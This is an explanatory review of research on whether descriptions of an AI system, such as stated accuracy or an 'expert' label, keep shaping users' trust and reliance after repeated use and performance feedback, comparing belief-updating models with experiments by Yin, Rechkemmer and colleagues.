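# Do framing effects on trust in AI survive repeated use and performance feedback?

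## What a framing effect is and what it would mean for one to last

A framing effect on trust in AI is a difference in trust that comes from how people hear a system described rather than how well it works. Suppose two accountants, Ines and Paul, start using the same AI assistant for tax questions. Ines has read that the assistant is an expert in tax law, while Paul has read that it is still learning. Each asks it the same ten questions, looks up the correct answer after every one, and finds that it got eight right. Ines probably trusted the assistant more than Paul did before the first question. Researchers who study how long framing effects last want to know whether she still trusts it more after the tenth question, or the hundredth.

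Framing here means whatever people hear, read or see about a system before they use it, while the system's performance stays the same. It may concern the system's role, expertise, motives or likeness to a human being. It may also be a number, such as a developer's claim that a model is right 90% of the time. This is the *stated accuracy*, which users can later compare with the *observed accuracy*, the success rate they see for themselves (80% for Ines and Paul). Performance must stay the same because, if the "expert" assistant really answered better than the "learner", its better answers could explain a difference in trust.

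### Trust, reliance and calibration

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See gave a widely cited definition of trust as a person's attitude that a machine or another person will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Earlier writers had used the word for a belief, an attitude, an intention or an act. Lee and See put these in a sequence, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and *reliance* is the act, such as following the system's advice, switching to its answer or leaving it to run unsupervised. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording what people do.

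Reliance can depend on more than trust, including how much time a person has, how much effort the system takes to use and how confident they are in their own ability. Suppose Paul still doubts the assistant after ten questions, but copies its answer because he has a return due in an hour and knows little about the tax in question. Ines trusts the assistant but does not rely on it, because her firm makes her work out every figure by hand. Self-confidence alone can make a large difference. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people who were unsure of their own answer still came round to a chatbot's answer 61% of the time, after seeing it argue for the wrong one four times in a row. In a companion experiment with people who were confident of their answers, the figure was 21%.

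Such mismatches also occur outside the laboratory. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students who doubted the competence of AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily anyway. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), describes mismatches in both directions. Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, while others rate AI moral advisers below human ones but shift their judgments about as much in response to either.

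Trust attitudes and behaviour are only loosely related across individuals. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the published correlations and found them quite low on average. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reported a correlation of .425 between trust questionnaire scores and following the AI's advice, which means that differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people followed it. A framing effect could therefore disappear from questionnaire scores but persist in behaviour, or the reverse, and a study that measures only one cannot show whether the effect lasted in the other.

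Some philosophers hold that a machine cannot strictly be trusted, because trust presupposes good will in the other party. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as if they had intentions, whether or not they do, and separate *performance trust* (does it work?) from *moral trust* (is it ethical and sincere?). Many trust questionnaires mix the two, which complicates research on framing because some introductions describe an AI's competence and others its motives. Ten tax answers can test the claim that an assistant is an expert, but they hardly test the claim that a companion app cares about its user. A frame about motives may therefore outlast feedback on accuracy simply because that feedback doesn't test it.

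*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so undermined the benefits. If the tax assistant's long-run accuracy is 80%, Ines and Paul are well calibrated when each expects about eight answers in ten to be right.

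This is not quite enough for using the system well. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) applies a stricter standard, under which a person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Ines could expect exactly eight right answers in ten and still accept both of the wrong ones.

### Trust before use and trust during use

Psychologists also divide trust by when it forms. Hoff and Bashir proposed an influential version in 2015, which *The More You Know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) sets out in four parts. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, regardless of the system. Situational trust depends on the setting and the user's state. Initial learned trust is a person's assessment of a particular system based on what they know before using it, and dynamic learned trust develops as they use it. Later papers rearrange the scheme slightly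 but still separate trust formed before first use from trust formed afterward. *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) uses three layers, leaving out situational trust, while *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust* (Cui, Tu and Itoh, 2023) distinguishes trust during a task from trust after it.

Framing affects initial learned trust, while the performance users observe affects dynamic learned trust. Whether a framing effect lasts depends on how much of the initial trust carries over. Miller and colleagues list five kinds of evidence people use to judge a system: its reputation, purpose, inner process, performance and appearance. An introduction can touch on all five, but people see the performance for themselves only by using the system. Miller and colleagues also propose that new information changes trust to the extent that it differs from what the person expects.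 If so, the same record should move Ines's and Paul's trust in opposite directions and narrow the gap between them, because eight out of ten is disappointing from an expert but a pleasant surprise from a beginner.

People's general disposition to trust makes a lasting framing effect hard to observe. Cui and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with an automatic weapons detector, in which operators with higher initial trust also had higher trust after using it. That correlation cannot show that a framing effect lasted, because a trusting person will score high both times however the detector was introduced. Researchers have to assign the introductions at random to separate the two explanations.

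Trust also affects how much evidence a person sees. Lee and See describe how people who distrust a system leave it unused, learn little about what it can do, and so have no chance to build trust in it. A small difference at the start may lead one operator to use the automation and another to work by hand, after which the first operator's trust can grow while the second's declines. If Paul gives up on the assistant after two questions, his low opinion of it will last even if he is willing to change his mind, because he never sees the remaining eight answers. An experiment that shows everybody the same ten answers prevents this. It may therefore understate how long framing effects last among people who are free to stop using the system.

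### Three meanings of "survive"

In the plainest sense, a framing effect survives if people who heard "expert" still trust the system more, or rely on it more, after feedback than people who heard "still learning". To show this, researchers need to assign people to the two descriptions at random, keep the system's performance identical, and measure trust or reliance in both groups before and after the feedback. Without the earlier measurement, they can't tell whether a small difference between the groups has shrunk or was always small. That measurement is often missing; according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), most studies up to then had measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment.

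Researchers often express the size of such a gap as *eta squared*, which the statistics tutorial *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* defines as the percentage of variance that the independent variable accounts for. Here, that is the share of variation in trust scores that is associated with the introduction people received. Eta squared ranges from 0 to 1, so a value of 0.05 means that the introduction accounts for 5% of the variation.

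Ines and Paul could both reason well and still give different estimates, because ten answers are weak evidence. A system that is right 60% of the time in the long run will get at least eight out of ten about one time in six, and a system that is right 95% of the time will get eight or fewer about one time in twelve. After a hundred answers, eighty of them right, neither long-run figure would be plausible, and a large gap between Ines's and Paul's estimates would be much harder to justify.

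A stronger claim is that the introduction has become an *anchor*, a first belief that keeps pulling later judgments towards it more than the evidence warrants. To test this, researchers have to show people a record that plainly contradicts the introduction, then ask for a judgment they can score, such as how many of the last hundred answers were correct. If eighty were correct and Ines remembers eighty-eight, while colleagues who read no description remember eighty on average, the introduction is probably still biasing her. A trust rating of six out of seven could not establish this, because nobody knows what the correct rating would be. The bias can also push judgments away from the introduction. People may judge an experience as closer to their expectation than it was (assimilation), or judge it by how far it exceeded or fell short of that expectation (contrast).

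An introduction may also have a lasting effect on *error tolerance*, which is higher the less a person's trust or reliance falls after the system makes a mistake. Groups given different introductions can look identical until that happens. Suppose that after ten answers Ines and Paul both rate their trust at 70 out of 100. The assistant then gets an easy question wrong. Ines, who had heard that it was an expert, drops to 50, and Paul drops to 65. A study that stopped at the tenth answer would have reported that the framing effect was gone.

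To detect a difference in tolerance, researchers must expose both groups to the same error at the same point, measure trust just before and just after it, and compare the two drops. Different starting levels complicate the comparison, because a person whose trust starts at 90 can lose more than a person who starts at 20. The drop can also be temporary. In a driving simulator, Kraus and colleagues found that a malfunction lowered trust only among drivers who had not learned about such faults beforehand. Their trust recovered as the car went on driving without errors, so a single questionnaire at the end of the drive could have missed the difference.

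### Repeated use and performance feedback

Ines and Paul looked up every answer, which gave them *performance feedback*, information that shows users whether the system's outputs were right. A person can use a system every day and get very little of it. A programmer finds out in seconds if code will not run, but someone who asks a chatbot about a pension or a quarrel with a friend may not learn for years, if ever, whether the answer was right.

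Jones and colleagues separated the effect of use from that of feedback by giving people five conversations with a chatbot and showing only some of them the correct answers. Only the people who saw the answers came to adjust their reliance to the chatbot's accuracy. For everyone else, a chatbot that was always wrong was still as persuasive after four rounds as one that was always right. Participants in these experiments saw either an authoritative answer on the screen or no feedback at all. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that feedback in ordinary life can be subtle and indirect, and can come from unreliable sources.

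Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges from real conversations in which a user had replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. An automated classifier judged that the user had asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of them. This figure measures doubt that users voiced to the chatbot, not feedback they received. A user who asks "are you sure?" gets a reply from the same system that made the claim, and one who looks the answer up elsewhere may leave no trace in the transcript.

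The length of a study is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence its participants had. In a *single-session experiment*, where introduction, use and measurement happen in one sitting, researchers can fit in a hundred answers with feedback on each. In a *longitudinal study*, where they measure the same people on several occasions over days, weeks or months, participants may get almost no feedback. If a framing effect faded within an hour in the laboratory but lasted a month in an office, its persistence in the office would not show that framing withstands evidence, because the office workers might not have had any.

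## What theories of belief updating predict

Theories of belief updating describe how people revise an opinion as they get new evidence. Here, the framing effect is the gap in trust between people who were told an AI is an "expert" and people who were told it is "still learning". Each theory predicts how this gap changes as people check more of the AI's answers. Their predictions differ on how fast the gap closes, whether it closes completely and whether it can reverse.

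### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating is the usual standard for how a rational person should learn. The person starts with a *prior*, which is their earlier belief, and combines it with each new observation, weighting the two by how much evidence each provides. For a success rate, a convenient prior is the Beta distribution, whose two numbers act like counts of successes and failures the person has already seen. Suppose the word "expert" gives Ines a prior of Beta(18, 2). She then expects the tax assistant to be right 90% of the time, as if she had already seen it get 18 answers right and 2 wrong. The word "learner" gives Paul a prior of Beta(12, 8), so he expects 60%. The strength of a prior is its total number of imaginary answers, which is 20 for both Ines and Paul.

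Ines and Paul each add the assistant's real answers to their imaginary ones. If the assistant gets c out of n answers right, Ines expects an accuracy of (18 + c)/(20 + n) and Paul expects (12 + c)/(20 + n). After 20 answers with 16 right, she expects 85% and he expects 70%. The gap between their expectations is 6/(20 + n), which doesn't depend on c. It is 30 percentage points at the start, 15 after 20 answers, 10 after 40 and 5 after 100.

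The gap halves when n equals the strength of the prior. If Ines and Paul had held their first opinions ten times as firmly, they would have needed 200 answers to halve it. Each halving also takes twice as many answers as the one before. With their actual priors, the first takes 20 answers, the second another 40, and the third another 80.

The assistant's real accuracy does not appear in the formula. An assistant that was right 30% of the time would lower both estimates, but the gap between them would close at the same rate as with one that was right 80% of the time.

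This holds only if both labels carry equal weight. Suppose Ines takes "expert" for advertising and gives it the weight of two imaginary answers, Beta(1.8, 0.2), while Paul's prior is still worth 20. If the assistant then gets 10 of 20 answers right, Ines's estimate falls from 90% to 54% and Paul's from 60% to 55%. She now expects slightly less than he does, so a reversal of a point or two is compatible with rational learning. A larger loss of trust after a mistake is also compatible with it. With the original priors, an error on the first question would lower Ines's estimate by 4.3 points and Paul's by 2.9, because the error is further from what she expected.

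### Slow updating and anchoring

People tend to revise their beliefs about AI in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but by too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant for thirty questions, ten each on grammar, travel planning and pictures. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. For each question, people chose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to the assistant. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant's next answer would be right.

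The researchers measured the strength of each person's prior by asking in advance what the person would believe if the next answer turned out right, and if it turned out wrong. The closer the two replies were, the stronger the prior. Ines, for example, would reply 90.5% and 85.7%. People's estimates then moved about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribed. If Ines and Paul took half of each Bayesian step, the gap between them would still be 0.21 after 20 answers, and halving the original gap would take 60 answers instead of 20.

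The estimates also carried over between tasks. People who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher, although the tasks had little in common and the assistant's accuracy differed between them. A framing effect might spread the same way to tasks the introduction didn't cover.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, went back to the same data and found that the average combined two kinds of estimates. After feedback, 67.3% did not change at all, while movement among the rest was about 95% of the Bayesian step. The researchers warn against concluding that people are nearly Bayesian whenever they learn, because selecting only the estimates that moved inflates the figure. An unchanged estimate is also hard to interpret, since it may reflect a fixed belief, a change too small to report, rounding or boredom.

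Some of this stubbornness was probably real. People who never changed their estimate in all 30 questions saw feedback just as surprising as everyone else's, but their final estimates were off by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the others. If a third of the people in each group never changed their first estimate, the gap between the group averages could not fall below 0.10, however quickly everyone else learned.

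People who anchor adjust from their first estimate but stop short of the right answer, whereas slow learners eventually reach it. Suppose Ines and Paul permanently give 20% of the weight to the accuracy they first expected and 80% to the Bayesian estimate. After 100 answers, the gap between them is 0.10, twice what it would be without the anchor. But two unanchored Bayesians whose priors were worth 50 answers instead of 20 would also be 0.10 apart at that point. It would take many more answers to distinguish the two explanations. After 1,000 answers, the anchored pair would still differ by 0.06 and the unanchored pair by 0.01. A gap that remains after 100 answers is therefore poor evidence of anchoring, unless the researchers also measured how firmly people held their first belief.

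### Learning from prediction errors

Psychologists often describe learning with a simpler formula, the *delta rule*. After each answer, people move their estimate by a fixed fraction of the difference between what they expected and what happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the learning rate. The rule quantifies Miller and colleagues' proposal that new information changes trust to the extent that it differs from expectation. Each answer multiplies the gap between Ines and Paul by 1 − α. With a learning rate of 0.03, a gap of 0.30 shrinks to 0.16 after 20 answers, 0.09 after 40 and 0.01 after 100. At first the gap shrinks much as it does under Bayesian updating, but it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with each answer, because delta-rule learners gradually forget both old evidence and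 the introduction.

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) compared eight models on data from 240 students who classified ships with help from an automated adviser. After each of 120 or 160 classifications, the students saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the adviser's next classification would be right. A Bayesian model that gave old and recent answers equal weight did poorly. It was the best model for at most 9% of the students in any condition, counting only those whose data clearly favoured one model.

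A delta rule with two speeds did best in seven of the eight conditions. It assumes that people keep a slow-moving estimate and a fast-moving one, and normally report the slow one. When the estimates differ by more than a threshold, people report the fast one, as if something about the system had changed. In most conditions the adviser's accuracy shifted without warning, which makes recent answers more informative and so favours this model. But the model also did best in the condition where accuracy stayed at 75% throughout.

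The average slow learning rates were between 0.01 and 0.04. At those rates, a framing effect would take between 17 and 69 answers to halve.

With two speeds, a framing effect can also reverse for a while. Suppose Ines's slow estimate is 85% and Paul's is 70%, and a run of correct answers has brought both fast estimates to 95%. The assistant then makes two mistakes in a row. With the average parameters of the students whose adviser began at 90% accuracy, both fast estimates drop to 40%. Ines's slow estimate is now 80%. Its gap from her fast estimate exceeds the threshold, so she reports the fast estimate, 40%. Paul's slow estimate is 66%, and his gap is just short of the threshold, so he reports 66%. After a few more correct answers, Ines returns to her slow estimate and again trusts the assistant more than Paul does. An experimenter who measured trust right after the mistakes would conclude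 that the "expert" label had lowered it.

Individuals varied a great deal. Between 9% and 37% of the students with clear results, depending on the condition, best fitted a model in which people keep their estimate until the evidence convinces them it is wrong, then jump to a new one. For such people, the way an AI is introduced keeps its full effect until they make that jump and then loses it all at once, although the average effect over a group can still decline smoothly. Another 7% to 47% best fitted a model with no learning.

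A learning model can also show which kinds of wrong belief are hard to give up. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, along with an AI's guess at the most common colour and a confidence figure. People judged whether the guess was right and were told immediately whether they were correct. The colours were equally common, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

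When the AI's confidence ran too high, people learned to discount it, and the share of guesses they judged correctly rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. In a reversed condition, where high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, people reached only 69%. In that condition, 44% of people scored no higher than 60% in the last twenty rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions. According to the fitted model, these people had stopped treating high confidence as a good sign but had not learned that it was a bad one. An introduction that only exaggerates may therefore be easier to correct than one that says the opposite of what is true.

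Learning rates also depended on how the AI presented itself. Among people who saw an overconfident AI, general trust moved more after a wrong guess (a learning rate of 0.46) than after a correct one (0.29). Among people who saw an underconfident AI, it moved less after a wrong guess (0.14) than after a correct one (0.51). An introduction might also change both people's initial trust and how fast they learn, and the formulas above would then miss part of its effect.

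In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), people detected deepfakes with advice from an AI. A computational model indicated that their willingness to agree with the advice depended on their trust in the AI, which shifted with their expectations of its ability. None of these modelling studies randomly assigned people to different introductions for the same system. They show how people learn from a system's record, and the predictions about framing follow only if people learn in the same way whichever introduction they heard.

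### Confirmatory bias

The calculations so far assume that Ines and Paul agree about which answers were right. Confirmatory bias is the tendency to misread new information as support for what one already believes. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) uses a mathematical model to show that this bias makes people overconfident, and that they can become nearly certain of a false hypothesis however much evidence they receive.

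Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, but Ines and Paul have to judge each one for themselves. Ines is trusting and counts half of the 20 wrong answers as right. Paul is suspicious and counts a quarter of the 80 right answers as wrong. Ines has now counted 90 right answers and Paul 60, exactly what each of them expected. The gap between their estimates is still 0.30, and both are more certain than before.

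In *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018) found that clients' confirmation bias reinforced their first impressions of human financial advisers. Almost two thirds of participants made choices that fitted a model of learning with limited memory, in which people use unclear signals to strengthen their current beliefs. Because the bias depends on unclear signals, it should prolong framing effects far more for essays, legal opinions or advice about a quarrel than for arithmetic, where users can hardly count a wrong answer as right if the screen shows the correct one after every question.

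### Assimilation and contrast

People also judge whether an experience was good, and that judgment need not follow their estimate of accuracy. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) draws opposite predictions from two theories. According to assimilation theory, people see what they expected to see, so a flattering introduction raises ratings of the same performance. According to contrast theory, they react to the difference between expectation and performance, so a flattering introduction lowers ratings whenever the system falls short. In the paper's experiment with a chatbot that a human secretly operated, descriptions implying high competence lowered ratings, as contrast theory predicts, while descriptions implying warmth raised them, as assimilation theory predicts.

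Suppose people rate the assistant at its observed accuracy, plus half the amount by which it exceeded their expectation or minus half the amount by which it fell short. If observed accuracy is 80%, Ines, who expected 90%, rates it 75, and Paul, who expected 60%, rates it 90. Her expectation was 30 points higher than his before use, but her rating is now 15 points lower. Both could still say correctly that eight answers in ten were right. A trust questionnaire can therefore show a contrast effect while estimates of accuracy converge, as they should under Bayes' rule.

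How long the penalty lasts depends on what people compare the experience with. If Ines judges each week's answers against what she has come to expect, her disappointment should fade as her expectation falls towards 80%. If she keeps comparing the assistant with the original promise that it was an expert, her disappointment could last as long as she remembers the promise. Assimilation should last as long as the mismatch is small or vague enough to overlook. A user might not notice the difference between 90% and 80% accuracy over ten answers, but would find it hard to miss an assistant failing half the time.

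### Disuse

Finally, a framing effect can last because one group stops collecting evidence. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will afterwards avoid cold ones too. People who repeat what seems good and avoid what seems bad correct their overestimates through further use, but not their underestimates, because they stop trying the options they underrate. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, later showed that the bias remains even if people only use an option less, rather than avoid it completely, when they think poorly of it.

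Suppose Ines and Paul would each get 65% of the tax questions right on their own, and use the assistant only while they expect it to do better than that. Paul expects it to get 60% right, so he never uses it and his estimate doesn't change. Ines uses it, and her estimate falls from 90% towards the true 80%. The gap between their estimates narrows from 30 percentage points to 20 and stays there, even though neither has made a reasoning error. If the assistant were right only half the time, Ines's estimate would fall below 65% after 34 answers and she would stop using it, leaving a gap of just 5 points. Disuse therefore preserves the effect of an introduction that undersells a good system much more than the effect of one that oversells a bad system.

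This opposes the contrast effect. A modest introduction can lead users to rate a system more highly, but it can also persuade other people not to try it.

The evidence that selective experience leaves lasting false impressions is mixed. *The road not taken* (2026) reports two experiments, neither involving AI, in which the bias persisted in a setting with unpleasant outcomes but not in one with positive outcomes. If this carries over to AI, disuse should do most to preserve false impressions where a system's mistakes have unpleasant consequences. Experiments on AI often prevent disuse by design. Biswas and colleagues showed people the assistant's answer even when they had chosen to answer the question themselves.

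The table assumes two groups that hear different introductions to the same system, with the "expert" group more trusting at the start.

| Theory | Predicted curve | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | The gap shrinks ever more slowly, and halves after as many answers as the prior is worth | A wide gap after far more checked answers than the measured strength of the prior |
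| Delta rule | The gap shrinks by a constant share with each answer; with two speeds, it can reverse briefly after a run of errors | Recent answers count no more than old ones |
| Anchoring | The gap shrinks, then levels off above zero | The gap keeps falling towards zero over hundreds of answers |
| Confirmatory bias | The gap persists where answers are hard to judge | The gap fades just as fast for ambiguous answers as for clear ones |
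| Assimilation | The "expert" group goes on giving higher ratings while the mismatch is easy to overlook | The "expert" group gives lower ratings after a small shortfall |
| Contrast | The gap in ratings reverses once the system falls short of "expert" | The "expert" group still gives higher ratings after an obvious shortfall |
| Disuse | The gap persists if the "learner" group underrates the system and can stop using it | The gap fades just as fast when people can stop as when everyone sees every answer |

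## Experiments that state an accuracy figure and then show performance

A stated accuracy is the easiest kind of introduction for people to check against experience, because the claim and the model's performance are measured in the same units. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) used such introductions in three experiments with almost 3,800 people. Their models were simple classifiers that could only answer yes or no.

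### The speed-dating experiments

Participants worked with records of real speed-dating events. Each record described one person and their date, including what the person wanted in a partner and how they had rated the date for attractiveness, sincerity and other qualities. Participants predicted whether the person wanted to see the date again, then saw the model's prediction and could change their own. They did this 40 times. After the first 20, a feedback screen showed the percentage of those predictions that the participant and the model had each got right. Participants never learned which individual predictions were correct, and they got no feedback on the last 20.

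In the first experiment, 1,994 people read that the model's accuracy on a large set of speed daters was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or read no figure. All of them saw the same 40 records and the same model predictions, and the feedback screen always showed the model's accuracy as 80%. The stated figures were still true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models that had those accuracies on a separate set of 500 speed daters but made identical predictions for the 40 records.

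The researchers measured reliance in two ways. Agreement is the share of a participant's final answers that matched the model's. Switching is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changed to the model's answer. At the end, participants also rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model before and after the feedback.

Before the feedback, people followed the model more often if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate than if they had read 60%, 70% or no figure. People who read a low figure relied on the model about as much as people who read none. After the feedback, the differences were smaller. No two groups differed significantly in agreement, and most of the remaining differences in switching were between the 60% group and the 90% and 95% groups. Across all the groups together, though, stated accuracy still had a significant effect on both agreement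 and switching. Some participants could earn 10 cents for each correct answer on top of a flat $1.50, but the bonus made no difference before or after the feedback.

### How much of the effect remained

Eta squared makes the decline look steeper than it was. For switching it fell from 0.061 to 0.014, a drop of 77%. But eta squared is a share of variance, and variance is in squared units, so halving the gap between two groups cuts eta squared to about a quarter. Cohen's f avoids this problem. It measures how far apart the group averages are in standard deviations, the usual unit for how much individuals within a group differ:

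f = √(η² / (1 − η²))

| Measure | Eta squared before feedback | Eta squared after | f before | f after | Share of f remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 43% |
| Switching | 0.061 | 0.014 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 47% |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 40% |

The effect of the stated figure therefore fell by more than half but did not disappear. The remaining share may be slightly too high, because chance differences between groups raise eta squared even when an introduction has no effect. With five accuracy conditions and this many people, chance adds about 0.002, which matters more for the smaller values after feedback than for those before it. Subtracting this amount from the values before and after feedback leaves 35% to 44% of the original effect.

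The trust figures are less reliable than the behaviour figures. Participants gave both trust ratings at the end of the experiment, so for the "before" rating they had to recall their earlier trust after seeing the feedback.

These shares also roughly indicate how much weight people gave the stated figure. Under Bayesian updating, the share of a gap that remains after 20 answers is s/(s + 20), where s is the strength of the prior, measured in answers. If reliance rises in proportion to expected accuracy, a remaining share of 40% to 47% means that people treated the stated figure as worth 13 to 18 answers. The figure came from 500 test cases, and if people had given it that much weight, 96% of the gap would have remained. Participants had some reason to discount it, since they knew only that the test set was "large" and a model can do worse on new cases than on its test data. Even so, these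 results are little evidence that participants gave the introduction more weight than it warranted.

After feedback, average agreement and switching rose in every group, including those who had read 90% or 95%. The gap narrowed because reliance rose more among people who had read a low figure or none. If trust moves towards whatever a person observes, people who had read 95% should have relied on the model less after learning that it was right 80% of the time.

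Yin and colleagues suggest that people were comparing the model with themselves. The feedback screen showed both scores, and only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. To separate this explanation from others, the researchers looked at people who had scored above the model's stated accuracy but below its observed accuracy, such as someone who scored 65% with a model that was supposedly 60% accurate. These people also relied on the model more afterwards. The feedback may therefore have worked partly by showing people how bad they were at the task, not just how good the model was.

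### After good and poor performance

In the Bayesian account, the gap between two groups' expectations closes at the same rate whether the system does well or badly. The second experiment tested whether reliance follows a similar pattern. Yin and colleagues told 757 new participants that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. The model then got 11 of the first 20 predictions right in one version of the experiment and all 20 right in the other.

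After the poor record, the stated figure no longer had a significant effect on agreement or switching, but it still had a clear effect on both after the perfect record. Yin and colleagues reported p-values for these comparisons (the probability of a difference at least that large if the figure had no effect) but no effect sizes. Because the same people took part before and after the feedback, the p-values still allow a rough comparison of the effects. By that estimate, about 90% of the effect on switching remained after the perfect record, compared with at most a fifth after the poor one.

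The perfect record contradicted the 60% claim about as strongly as the poor record contradicted the 90% claim. A model that is right 90% of the time gets 11 or fewer out of 20 about once in 17,000 attempts, and a model that is right 60% of the time gets all 20 about once in 27,000. If people had simply dropped whichever claim the record contradicted, the two groups should have converged in both versions.

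In the third experiment, Yin and colleagues told 1,042 people that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, then showed them an accuracy of 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half. Everyone saw the same predictions in the second half. This time the stated figure affected trust at all three levels of observed accuracy, including 55%. The researchers think the wider gap between the stated figures made the effect large enough to detect. The 50% figure was also unusual because it is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, so participants who read it had in effect learned that the model was useless.

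The second experiment therefore does not prove that a poor record removes the effect completely. Its two versions also used different sets of predictions, so Yin and colleagues could not compare them directly. They only conjectured that the effect after feedback depends on observed accuracy.

### Estimates of accuracy and willingness to follow

*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) directly compares the effects of stated and observed accuracy. Its 1,224 participants did the same speed-dating task with a model whose stated accuracy was 60% or 90% and whose observed accuracy in the first half was 55% or 95%. In the second half, everyone saw the same predictions. The model also gave a confidence score with each prediction, always low for some participants and always high for others. After each prediction, participants estimated the chance that the model was right. This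 estimate matches the quantity in the Bayesian formula more closely than agreement or switching does.

After feedback, the effect of the stated accuracy on switching depended strongly on how well the model had done. People who had read 90% switched more than those who had read 60% when the model had done well, but not when it had done badly. Self-reported trust followed the same pattern. The table compares the effects on switching across experiments, using Cohen's f. For two groups of equal size, f is half the difference between their averages in standard deviations, so an f of 0.20 means the averages differed by 0.4 standard deviations.

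| Experiment | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Effect before feedback | Effect after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2019 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Second, 2019 | 60% or 90% | 55% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Second, 2019 | 60% or 90% | 100% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 2022 | 60% or 90% | 55% | 0.09 | About 0 |
| 2022 | 60% or 90% | 95% | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The values for the second experiment are estimates from its p-values and assume equal group sizes. The 2022 values after feedback combine the average effect with the reported difference between the good and poor records. All these values are uncertain, and the rise from 0.15 to 0.20 could be chance. But in both studies, the effect on reliance survives good performance much better than poor performance, contrary to what a simple Bayesian account of reliance would predict.

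By contrast, the stated figure affected people's estimates of the model's accuracy equally whether the model had done well or badly, as the Bayesian formula predicts. Rechkemmer and Yin report this result in the supplement to their paper. The effect was small from the start but did not fade after feedback. In the groups whose model got 55% right, reading a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised the average estimate by only 2.7 percentage points before feedback. The gap was 0.26 or 0.29 standard deviations before feedback, depending on the group, and 0.27 afterwards.

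A threshold could explain why a stated accuracy figure can change people's estimates without changing their behaviour. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may adopt the model's answer only if they think it likely enough to be right. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and people give the stated figure as much weight as 16 observed predictions. If they then see 20 predictions and 55% are right, those who read 60% expect an accuracy of 57% and those who read 90% expect 71%, so neither group adopts the model's answer. If 95% are right, the two groups expect 79% and 93%, and only those who read 90% adopt it. The gap between the groups' expectations is the same in both cases, but it affects behaviour only when the threshold falls within it.

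The participants' own accuracy fits this account. Without help, they got 53.6% of the first 20 predictions right on average, so they had little reason to abandon their own answers for those of a model that had been right 55% of the time, whatever they had read about it. The threshold alone doesn't explain why self-reported trust followed the same pattern as switching, but participants again rated their trust at the end and may have based their ratings on how often they remembered following the model.

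There is also some sign that participants were disappointed when the model fell short of its stated accuracy. In the second experiment of 2019, some participants read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it achieve 55%, and did even worse themselves. If they were comparing the model only with themselves, they should have relied on it more after the feedback, but they did not. Yin and colleagues suggest that the large shortfall from the stated figure may have cancelled the benefit of the comparison. This resembles a contrast effect, but neither study found a clear reversal in which people who had read 90% ended up trusting the model less than people who had read 60%.

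### Reminders and summary feedback

In both studies, the stated figure appeared again with each of the model's predictions, including those after the feedback screen. The lasting effect therefore need not come from an anchor in memory, since a participant who had forgotten the instructions could still have shown a framing effect in the second half by reading the number on the screen. The steady gap in people's estimates is especially open to this explanation because Rechkemmer and Yin asked for a probability each time just after showing the stated figure.

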